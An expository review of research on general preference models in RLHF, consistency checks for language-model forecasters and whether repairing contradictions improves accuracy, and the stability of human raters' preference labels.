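Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) got much better results from the same kind of model in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*. Their system reached a corrected win rate of 56.51%, compared with 41.92% for one trained by a standard method with a Bradley-Terry reward model, and its answers were 15% shorter. They credit the preference model's several dimensions. During training, the method scales each dimension separately, so the system can't gain much by improving only one quality, such as length. It also reduces a dimension's weight when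 that dimension starts to dominate.

Representing cycles probably contributed little to this improvement. In each dimension, the method averages a reply's results against the other replies in its group. In an evenly balanced cycle, every reply's average is zero, so the system learns nothing from the cycle and treats the replies as equal, just as it would with a single score.

The training method in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* supports the same conclusion. In round t, it multiplies the ranking part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part has zero weight in the first round and 0.42 in the third, compared with 1.58 for the ranking part in that round. Giving the cyclic part less weight seems to have helped, since with the smaller preference model this schedule achieved a corrected win rate of 44.75%, against 43.00% when both parts had full weight throughout.

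### Noise that looks like preference

A model that can represent any pattern of preferences can also represent accidental ones. The comparisons that Munos and colleagues published contain a cycle. The judge preferred one version of Nash-MD to the reward-trained system 50.1% of the time, the reward-trained system to a self-play version 51.1% of the time, and the self-play version to that version of Nash-MD 50.1% of the time. These margins are too small to be good evidence of a real preference, but an exact Nash solution for these percentages would choose the Nash-MD version 85% of the time. If each system had instead been given a single fitted score, the three scores would have been nearly equal.

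The same thing can happen when each pair has only a few labels, or when one rater would answer differently on another day. A neural network averages out some of this noise, but it also blurs real cycles.

A developer could test whether scores alone fit the data before allowing a cyclic part. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) develops such a test and points out that failing it doesn't prove that preferences are cyclic. Preferences form a cycle only if the cyclic part is large enough to outweigh the differences in score. Suppose the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0.5 for A over C. No scores fit exactly, and each pair has a cyclic part of 0.5, but raters still prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C.

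### A mix that is hard to explain

Even when a cycle is real, the Nash policy can be hard to justify to users. Suppose raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. A does best on average, and a Bradley-Terry model would rank it first. The Nash policy gives C two thirds of the time, and A and B one sixth of the time each. C gets the most weight because B is the only reply that beats it, and A beats B so easily that B rarely appears. If raters preferred A to B even more often, the system would give C more often too, although nobody's opinion of C had changed.

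That reasoning makes sense against an opponent who looks for a reply that beats the system's, but a user receives one reply and usually sees no others. Two people who ask the same question may get different replies for reasons unrelated to them, and a group that strongly prefers one reply gets it only by chance. If the developer knew each user's group, giving each group its favorite reply would serve all of them better than any mix.

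A general preference model can't supply that information because it stores only the percentage for each pair. Three equal groups with the rankings in Condorcet's paradox produce the same percentages as a population in which everyone has the same 67% cycle, so the model can't be used to distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency within them. It also lacks the single ranking that made scores convenient, so a developer who wants the best of 64 replies needs another rule for picking one. The obvious rule, taking the reply with the highest average chance of winning, is the Borda count, which ranks the replies as a Bradley-Terry model would have.

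## Whether consistent language model forecasters are more accurate

Few people will answer hundreds of related questions, which limits what studies of human forecasters can show about coherence and accuracy. A language model can answer thousands, and in a new chat it has no record of its earlier answers, so it can't adjust new ones to match. In studies of these models, the more consistent ones tend to be more accurate, but removing contradictions from a model's forecasts has usually improved accuracy only a little, and sometimes made it worse.

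### Questions whose answers have to agree

Testing a forecasting system's accuracy means waiting for events to happen, but its consistency can be checked immediately. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues automated these checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) to see whether they predict accuracy. They started with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that language models had written from news articles. The answers were all known by late August 2024, so the researchers could also measure accuracy with Brier scores. The events happened after the tested models' training data ended.

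GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then turned these into groups of related questions. It could write a negation or paraphrase of one question, or combine two questions into "both", "either" or "the second, given the first". Many pairs are unrelated, such as a question about SpaceX's value and one about Sri Lanka's rice harvest, so a model rated 2,000 candidate pairs for relevance and the researchers kept the best 200 for each check. Another model call removed groups whose wording didn't fit the intended logic.

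This produced ten kinds of check, each with a rule that the answers must satisfy. The checks were run on eight models, some of which were instructed to reason before answering. Most models answered 5,000 groups of questions, with each question in a separate query.

### The profit a bettor can guarantee

Paleka and colleagues measure every violation by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the answers. This is a Dutch book, except that the bettor trades with a market maker whose prices move as she buys and sells, because unlimited bets at fixed prices would bring unlimited profit. Moving a price from p₀ to p earns her ln(p/p₀) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) dollars if it doesn't, where a negative number is a loss.

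For the forecaster who gave an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.3, the bettor does best by moving these prices to 0.652 and 0.348.

| Outcome | Profit on the event | Profit on its negation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.083 | −0.072 | 0.011 |
| It doesn't happen | −0.138 | 0.149 | 0.011 |

She makes 1.1 cents either way. For any two answers a and b to a question and its negation, the guaranteed profit is

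−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

Paleka and colleagues count 0.01 or more as a failure, so the forecaster narrowly fails.

The new prices also serve as repaired forecasts. The figure of 0.652 comes from averaging the forecaster's two answers in log-odds, as Lindley and colleagues did. The bettor's payments are differences in logarithmic scores, so her profit equals the repaired answers' total gain in that score over the originals, across the group. The guarantee extends to conditional probabilities, where repair by squared distance could fail. If someone assigns 0.5 to B, 0.6 to A given B, and 0.2 to "A and B", the bettor moves the prices to 0.46, 0.53 and 0.25 and makes 1.3 cents in every outcome, as long as both sides call off the conditional bet if B doesn't happen.

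This measure penalizes contradictions more heavily near 0 and 1. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to 0.9, but they let the bettor guarantee a profit of 5.7 cents. The profit per dollar staked, which Andrews and Sarkar use, is 5 cents for both pairs.

### Which checks predict accuracy

For each check, Paleka and colleagues correlated the models' average violations with their Brier scores on the original questions. A positive correlation means models with larger violations were less accurate.

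| Check | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" is between its upper and lower limits | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check's strong correlation is limited evidence, because it is among the highest of ten and comes from at most 15 combinations of model and instructions. On the news questions, forecasters that did better on the negation check, the simplest of the ten, tended to be less accurate. A second measure, which compares each contradiction with the sampling error of a forecaster who had simulated the future many times, gave higher combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

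Better models may do better on every measure, including consistency and forecasting accuracy. Paleka and colleagues found that the same models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. With the arbitrage measure, ten consistency checks therefore predicted forecasting accuracy only slightly better than an exam unrelated to forecasting. But developers can write consistency checks for any topic and date. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028, where nobody can yet score forecasts in any other way.

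### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar found a closer link in a narrower test. They drew 100 stock-days, each one stock on one date in late 2025, and showed 15 models the stock's previous 60 daily returns, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. In separate chats, each model gave the probability that the next return would fall in each of four ranges (below −1, between −1 and 0, between 0 and 1, and above 1) and in each combination of them. This makes 14 events, excluding "none of them" and "any of them".

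A linear program then looks for the best bets, b₁ to b₁₄, at the stated probabilities, p₁ to p₁₄. It maximizes the bettor's worst result, which is

the minimum, over the four ranges, of the sum of bᵢ × (xᵢ − pᵢ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if event i includes the range and 0 if it doesn't, and a negative bᵢ is a bet against the event. The sizes of the bets can total at most one dollar.

| Measure | Best model | Worst model | Pairs of models it separates, out of 105 |
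|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed profit per dollar | 0.002 | 0.199 | 101 |
| Brier score | 0.197 | 0.216 | 32 |

The models differed about a hundredfold in incoherence but hardly at all in accuracy. Even so, ranking them by coherence gave a similar order to ranking them by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The narrow range of Brier scores isn't surprising, since a stock's next return is hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who ignored the stock's history and gave each event its long-run frequency would expect a score of about 0.205, near the middle of the models' range. The Brier ranking probably reflects how well each model matched those frequencies, and a model that matches them well will also be coherent. The result may not carry over to questions about wars or elections, where some forecasters know much more than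 others.

Part of the correlation is also built in, because both measures use the same 14 answers. A guaranteed profit of 0.199 means every coherent forecast differs from the model's by at least 0.199 on some event. By the dominance theorem, moving that model's answers to the nearest coherent set would lower its Brier score by at least 0.0028 whatever the stocks did. That is about a seventh of the gap between the best and worst models.

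Information from after the forecast date can also leak into tests on past events in many ways, as Paleka et al. (2026) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. Several of the 15 models were trained on data from after the period that Andrews and Sarkar studied. A model that had memorized the returns would be perfectly coherent and accurate, so leakage could produce the correlation between coherence and accuracy that the researchers were looking for.

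### Random variation and systematic contradictions

A model's answers can vary from one run to the next, which would make them incoherent even if the model had no consistent bias. Andrews and Sarkar tested this on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI and the most coherent of the 15 models. It gave identical answers in all five runs 95% of the time, and averaging the runs reduced incoherence only modestly. Random variation therefore explains little of its incoherence.

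When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events into one query, the incoherence almost disappeared, leaving about as much as rounding would cause. Asking about an event together with its complement also reduced incoherence, but pairing less closely related events increased it.

Irrelevant remarks in the prompt could raise incoherence tenfold. The largest increase came from a note by someone who admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. A remark that the person's phone battery was at 70% also raised incoherence. If such a number pulls the answers for both an event and its complement towards 0.7, they will sum to more than 1.

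Random variation matters more when a model searches the web before each answer. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-5.1 with a search tool. The model's probabilities for an event and its complement should sum to 1, but the root-mean-square gap was about 0.22. Averaging ten runs of each question cut the squared gap by 76%. If the runs were independent, this implies that about 85% of the squared gap was random variation. For sets of three or more exclusive outcomes whose probabilities should have summed to 1, the random share was only about a quarter, so most of the squared gap would remain however many runs were averaged.

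In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) measured variation and contradiction together. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, on 160 items that each had three possible labels. The sum of Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what its variation between runs would produce. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14.

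Li and colleagues also showed that a model's measured incoherence can vary with how researchers extract its probabilities. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, the average gap was 0.293 when they used the likelihood that its first word would be "yes" or "no", and 0.122 when the model wrote its probabilities as numbers. With the first method, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 cases. A ranking of models by coherence therefore depends partly on the extraction method.

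Newer models do better on the simplest checks. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its complement added up to almost exactly 1. But GPT-5.1's large gaps in the study by Yuan and colleagues suggest that this consistency doesn't hold when each question starts a separate web search.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested how models revise probabilities when new evidence arrives, such as when they identify invented proteins from a series of experiments. Models that answered without reasoning first generally violated Bayes' theorem, but reasoning models followed it exactly on the simpler problems. When they could also run code, they came close to following it even on problems with no exact formula.

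### What happened when researchers removed the arbitrage

In language models, as in people, accuracy and consistency may both come from knowing more, so a correlation between the two across models doesn't show that repairing a model's forecasts will make them more accurate. To find out, researchers have to repair the forecasts and score them again.

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that does this automatically. For each question, it generates related questions, asks GPT-4o-mini for all the forecasts, and moves them to the prices the bettor would choose. It can then repeat the process, starting from the repaired forecasts. The results below are for the news questions.

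| Rule used in the repair | Brier score after one round | Brier score after four rounds | Overall inconsistency after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.030 |
| Event and negation | 0.204 | 0.201 | 0.046 |
| Paraphrases agree | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.026 |
| Both of these rules | 0.188 | 0.202 | 0.031 |
| P(A) is the weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B) | 0.172 | 0.173 | 0.017 |

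The repairs reduced violations of the rules they used. After four rounds of the negation repair, for example, violations of the negation rule fell from 0.036 to 0.004. But accuracy also fell, and the forecasts broke other rules more often. Paleka and colleagues concluded that removing arbitrage didn't reliably improve accuracy.

The guarantee against losing accuracy doesn't apply here, because it covers the group's total logarithmic score, while the researchers computed a Brier score for only the original question. The negation repair may also have moved good answers closer to worse ones. In the data from Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their complements, although a forecaster who understood both equally well would score the same on each.

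The two repairs that improved accuracy both combine several estimates of the same probability. Averaging answers to paraphrases is much like asking the same question again, so some of the gain may have come from reducing random variation. Paleka and colleagues could afford to try only a few repairs on one inexpensive model. Applying all ten rules through four levels of repetition would have cost about $2,500 per question.

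### Probabilities recovered from inside a model

Before a language model writes an answer, it represents the question as a long list of numbers called an embedding. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) looked in these embeddings for probabilities more coherent than the ones the model writes down. They used Gemma-2-9b, a small open model, and 1,728 questions about dice, such as the chance of rolling a 5, each paired with a question about the opposite event.

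They trained a second network to compress each embedding into ten numbers and then rebuild it. When the first number changed sign, the network had to produce the embedding of the opposite question. An event's log-odds also change sign when the event is negated, so the researchers interpreted this number as the event's log-odds. They never gave the network the true probabilities. The table shows the results on 480 new questions and their opposites.

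| Source of the probabilities | Average gap between the sum and 1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The model's written answers | 0.137 | 0.093 |
| Written answers, each divided by the pair's sum | 0.002 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.101 |

Both methods removed most of the incoherence, but neither changed accuracy significantly, and the errors grew slightly. These figures give little support to Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that models have a hidden ability to judge probabilities more accurately than they write them.

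Squared-distance repair would have been safer here, because dividing by the sum can increase the squared error. Zhu and colleagues had more success by putting both questions in one prompt and letting the model reason before answering, which significantly improved both coherence and accuracy.

### Repair by judging what is plausible

FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* reports better results for repair, using a broader idea of consistency. Nine agents, which are language models that research each question before answering, forecast 1,430 questions about recent events from a frozen copy of the web. Their forecasts rarely broke the laws of probability, but some made little sense together. For example, an agent might give an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These forecasts are coherent, but they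 imply an 87.5% chance that Russia invades Austria if it invades any such country.

A reviewing model looks for such combinations and changes the forecasts to make them more plausible. It works through the questions in date order, so it never uses a question that the agent couldn't yet have seen. FutureSearch measures an agent's inconsistency by how far the reviewer moves the agent's forecasts. The most consistent agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, needed an average change of 0.96 percentage points per question and was also the most accurate. The least consistent, based on Claude Sonnet 5, needed 2.04 points and was the least accurate. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85.

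Repair lowered the Brier scores of all nine agents. Four of the improvements were statistically significant, at 0.0017 to 0.0031, and the other five were 0.0003 to 0.0014. These are small, but 0.003 is about the gap between the second- and fourth-best agents. The agents whose forecasts the reviewer changed most also tended to improve most.

This isn't a clean test of consistency, because the reviewer uses its own judgment about what is likely. Changing the 7% for Austria to 0.1% takes knowledge about Russia and Austria that the rules of probability don't provide. If the reviewer knows something the agent missed, its review will improve the forecast whether or not the original answers conflicted. The measure of inconsistency has the same problem. A well-informed reviewer will change poor forecasts more, so the size of its changes would track accuracy even if it ignored whether the forecasts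 were consistent with each other.

FutureSearch also has a commercial interest in these results, because it builds forecasting systems and developed both the benchmark and the repair. It discloses some weaknesses, including that Claude Opus 5's training data ended close to the dates of the questions. It tested for leaked information and found none.

### Consistency or a second look

One way to separate these explanations is to give the reviewer a second look without any related questions. Yuan and colleagues, at the investment firm Bridgewater and MIT, ran such a test. They took 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a public question set, and had a language model write related ones for each, such as the complement or a weaker version of the event. GPT-5.1 used web search to forecast all of them. The researchers then trained a smaller model to read the forecasts and reasoning for each group,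 which averaged about seven questions, and produce new forecasts. They rewarded it about equally for accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts.

The full method lowered the Brier score on the original questions by 9.3%. Yuan and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and compared it with simpler repairs. The last column shows the change in squared errors on sets of answers that should add up to 1.

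| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Full method without the reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Ten runs of the same question in place of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| Full method without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent set by squared distance | −2.8% | −100% |
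| GPT-5.1 told to make the answers consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

Removing the reward for consistency did not significantly change accuracy, nor did replacing the related questions with repeated runs of the same question. Removing GPT-5.1's reasoning eliminated most of the gain, and what remained was about as large as the gain from moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a trained model reexamining the evidence, and it doesn't need contradictory answers to do so.

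The second row also suggests that improving accuracy can make forecasts more consistent. A model trained without any reward for consistency still halved the violations, presumably because better estimates of related events fit together better. That would help explain why accurate models are usually consistent, even though making forecasts consistent does little for their accuracy.

Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set helped a little, and it requires neither training nor the forecaster's reasoning. But Yuan and colleagues point out that, as with the election forecaster, this repair can't identify which forecast is wrong and may change a correct one for the worse. The model's reasoning might show which forecast to trust.

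### Forecasters that are consistent and wrong

When GPT-5.1 tried to fix its own answers, its forecasts became perfectly consistent but less accurate. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency checks could likewise learn to pass them without forecasting any better.

FutureSearch argues that serious forecasters are unlikely to be consistent and wrong, because many individually reasonable answers would all have to err in a coordinated direction. But a single mistaken belief can cause such errors, since it affects every forecast that depends on it. Suppose one model's forecasts reflect a belief that a central bank will soon cut interest rates. It gives a probability of 0.9 to a cut by June, 0.1 to no cut by June, and 0.95 to a cut by September, which are consistent. A second model gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.45, which are inconsistent because the first two add up to 0.9 instead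 of 1. If the bank doesn't cut rates by September, the first model's average Brier score is 0.84 and the second's is 0.15, where lower is better.

A consistency check would rank the first model above the second, and moving each model's answers to the nearest consistent set would leave the first model's forecasts unchanged. Comparing several models might expose the mistake, but only if the others didn't share it. Models trained on much of the same text could easily make the same mistake about the central bank, and their forecasts would then be consistent across models as well as within each one.

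## Whether raters' labels reflect stable preferences

Fitting scores to contradictory labels assumes that the rater has a stable preference, which her labels reflect imperfectly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes this assumption as standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If a rater has no preference, or forms a new one each time, the fitted scores won't describe anything she wants.

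In 1964, Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who rate AI responses often do the same, and looks for evidence in two public datasets.

### Similar prompts with different scores

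The first dataset, PRISM, has ratings of AI systems from 1,500 people in 75 countries. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Each person wrote an opening message, saw replies from up to four models, and scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100, which raters didn't see. The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model, and at each later turn the person scored two more of its replies.

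The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In it, 100 people judged, on a scale from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for an AI system to answer each of 150 prompts. The prompts run from benign to clearly harmful, with many borderline cases.

Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms repeated questions to test consistency, so Ghafouri and colleagues used embeddings to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. On a scale where 1 means identical, they required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. In the most striking case, one person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

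These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores, and they treat any larger shift as more than ordinary noise. But if the shifts followed a bell curve, about 32% would be larger than that anyway.

Many of the pairs also contain different replies, which may deserve different scores. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from a much larger set of 43,933 pairs, in which 54.9% had scores at least 15 points apart. PRISM has about 8,000 conversations, most with four opening replies. Four replies make six pairs, so the opening turns alone would supply about 40,000 pairs of replies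 to the same prompt. Most of the inconsistencies in this larger set are probably raters preferring one model's reply to another's.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. Its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of these pairs one prompt is more harmful than the other. In one of the four, the first prompt asks how a school records students' grades, and the second asks what personal details it keeps. A rater who scored the second prompt 20 points higher would count towards the 35.7%, although she had noticed a real difference. About 106 of the 240 inconsistent observations are like this.

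A later, stricter analysis in the same paper finds strong inconsistency in 78 of the 673 observations, or 11.6%. In 47 of these, a rater gave scores more than 30 points apart to prompts the researchers considered equivalent. In the other 31, a rater scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher.

### Four explanations for a changed score

Ghafouri and colleagues sort inconsistent answers into four categories. They apply these categories to the 44 PRISM pairs in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. The two scores in each pair differed by 15 to 90 points, 35 on average.

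| Category | What happened | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no preference but had to answer | The reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater formed a judgment on the spot from whatever stood out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the reply or the task | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
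| Genuine preference | The rater had a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply that agreed with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, treat constructed preferences cautiously, fix the form or screen the raters when there are artifacts, and train on genuine preferences. A reward model averages all four kinds of label together, which loses the differences between them.

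The 44 cases can't show how common each category is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also depends heavily on whether a researcher thought anyone could have a preference about the content. The researchers classified all 18 cases about greetings, thanks and other generic messages as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 about opinions, values or creative tasks.

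PRISM's design suggests other explanations. People scored each reply next to others, so the same greeting could have been the worst reply on the screen in one conversation and the best in another. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* that the best and worst opening replies in a conversation were typically 52 points apart.

Some pairs may come from the same occasion. Several of the published examples, such as a message thanking the model for its advice, make sense only in the middle of a conversation. At that stage, PRISM showed two replies from the same model at once. If the two were identical, a person might have scored one and ignored the other. Four of the nine published PRISM examples include a score of exactly 50, which would be consistent with an untouched slider if the slider started in the middle.

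The evidence that wording changes harm judgments comes from three pairs of PluriHarms prompts.

| Subject of both prompts | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Unsafe operation of a nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

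One rater gave the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. Ghafouri and colleagues call the two requests semantically identical, but a single researcher made that judgment. The first prompt mentions ignoring alarms and the second mentions maximizing power output, so a rater might reasonably read the first as sabotage and the second as reckless management.

### Stricter raters and flipped labels

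Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent raters change the result when their scores are pooled. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated the variance of each rater's scores within each theme. They divided this by the variance expected in a random group of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater scored the theme's prompts no more alike than a random selection of prompts.

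Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average score was −0.65. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratio, so a developer couldn't use them to screen out inconsistent raters.

To see the effect on labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They report that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. But in their appendix, using only the more consistent half of the raters flipped the label for 17 of the 150 prompts, and using only the less consistent half flipped it for 11. The 18.6% figure matches the sum of the two (28 of 150), so removing the inconsistent raters seems to have flipped the label for 11.3% of prompts.

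If inconsistent raters do lean towards lower scores, this is a problem for any method that assumes symmetric noise, because it expects errors in both directions to cancel. Suppose reliable raters give a prompt 57 on average and unreliable ones give it 44. With equal numbers of each, adding more raters brings the overall average closer to 50.5 and shrinks the margin of error around that wrong number. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a more elaborate model could estimate how lenient and how noisy each rater is, but object that it would still treat answers with no information as merely noisier than the rest.

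However, the ratio may not measure unreliability. Suppose five prompts about hacking range from harmless to dangerous. One rater is alarmed by the whole subject and scores them 90, 90, 95, 100 and 100. Another distinguishes between the prompts and scores them 5, 20, 50, 80 and 100, so her scores vary far more within the theme and have a lower average. If the two raters' scores vary equally across the dataset, the filter will keep the first rater and remove the second. Since the PluriHarms prompts were designed to differ in harmfulness, this could produce some of the link between inconsistency and leniency.

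So flipping a label doesn't necessarily correct it, because any two groups with different averages will disagree about prompts near the cutoff, and PluriHarms has many of those. PluriHarms doesn't show which label was right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### The same comparison asked twice

Repeating a question exactly gives clearer evidence. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two replies to messages from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them rejudged 75 of the comparisons without seeing their earlier answers.

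| First answer | Preferred the same reply three days later |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Both | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The overall 68% is close to the 72.6% agreement between InstructGPT's labelers. The tasks were different, but some disagreement between raters may come from individual raters being inconsistent. Not all of the 32% who changed their answers reversed their preference, since the scale also allowed a tie. After this test, the researchers trained their reward model only on strong preferences, which should reduce noise but also removes the close calls. With so few comparisons, the gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance.

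*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, asked people which of two kidney patients should receive a transplant. It analyzed 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their characteristics shuffled each time. Depending on the comparison, people departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time. They did so least often when nearly all the characteristics favored the same patient. If everyone departed from their usual answer 20% of the time, any two of a person's answers to the same comparison would match 68% of the time, the same rate as in the study of ChatGPT users.

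Descriptive judgments seem to be steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people compared pairs of responses on a five-point scale for form, meaning and overall similarity. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points. Stability can also differ within one task. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's function. Months later, the expert divided the myths in much the same places but labeled the segments differently.

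PRISM also contains evidence of stable tastes. Chen and colleagues found that people gave higher scores to longer replies, but those who had asked for shorter ones in earlier conversations gave length less weight. These individual differences were stable but hard to estimate from about six conversations per person. Information about the person improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

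Kirk and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to several models without knowing which was which. They preferred models trained on the old PRISM ratings to the original model, so the ratings must have reflected some lasting preferences. Training on each person's own ratings added little to training on everyone's. The trained models also flattered users more and wrote longer replies, so the lasting preferences may include some that a developer wouldn't want to reinforce.

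### Order, wording and scales

Survey researchers have long known that people answer differently when asked whether a government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements than when asked whether it should "allow" them. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reviews similar effects in AI training data. In one experiment, annotators labeled 40.0% of tweets offensive when questions about hate speech and offensive language appeared on the same screen, but 33.8% under one of the other arrangements.

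Earlier items can also affect how raters label later ones. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that, during a second round of labeling, an annotator noticed that texts seemed more objective after several highly subjective ones. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so this effect may explain part of their disagreement.

People can contradict themselves when they answer the same question in two formats. Someone might choose a certain $14 over a 50% chance of $30 but put a higher price on the gamble. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) traces research on these preference reversals to experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in 1971. But it also cites recent experiments in which choices and valuations led to similar conclusions. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) tested AI feedback for this kind of contradiction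 by converting scores into rankings and checking whether these matched direct comparisons of the same replies.

Ghafouri and colleagues studied scores, but most reward models learn from comparisons, which can be consistent even when scores vary. Suppose a person's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, and she likes one reply 40 points more than another. If she scored the same reply twice, the two scores would differ by at least 15 points 29% of the time. If she scored both replies, she would put them in the wrong order only 0.2% of the time, but that would rise to 24% if she liked one reply only 10 points more.

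Raters also use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, the share of items given the highest or lowest score ranged from 10% to 81% across raters. Raters agreed with one another more when they compared items in pairs than when they scored them. Preference labels may therefore be more stable than 0-to-100 scores, at least when one reply is clearly better.

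### Inattention, weak preferences and averaging

Inattention probably explains a few of the cases Ghafouri and colleagues found, such as the high scores for replies that only repeated the user's message. But Keswani and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks and still found that answers changed. Their participants changed their answers more often on hard comparisons than on easy ones, whereas careless people should change both about equally often. They were also slightly less consistent when they took longer to answer.

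Another reply is that people have stable but weak preferences. Random utility models such as Bradley-Terry already allow for changed answers, because they add a random part to fixed values. If someone chooses A over B 75% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a lead of 1.10 points, and two of that person's answers would match only 62.5% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a preference can be defensible, but they object that the model can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from answers that depend on wording or order.

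The 68% agreement among ChatGPT users is what we'd see if people had an 80% chance of choosing one particular response in every comparison. We'd also see it if they had firm preferences in 36% of comparisons and chose at random in the rest. The second case would support Ghafouri and colleagues' view that many labels don't reflect any preference, but we can't tell the two cases apart by asking each question twice.

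Developers can also reply that random errors average out at scale, which is partly right for non-attitudes. If half the raters choose A 75% of the time and the other half choose at random, A wins 62.5% of the time. A stays ahead, but its fitted lead shrinks from 1.10 points to 0.51. More labels will make that estimate more precise without restoring the original lead.

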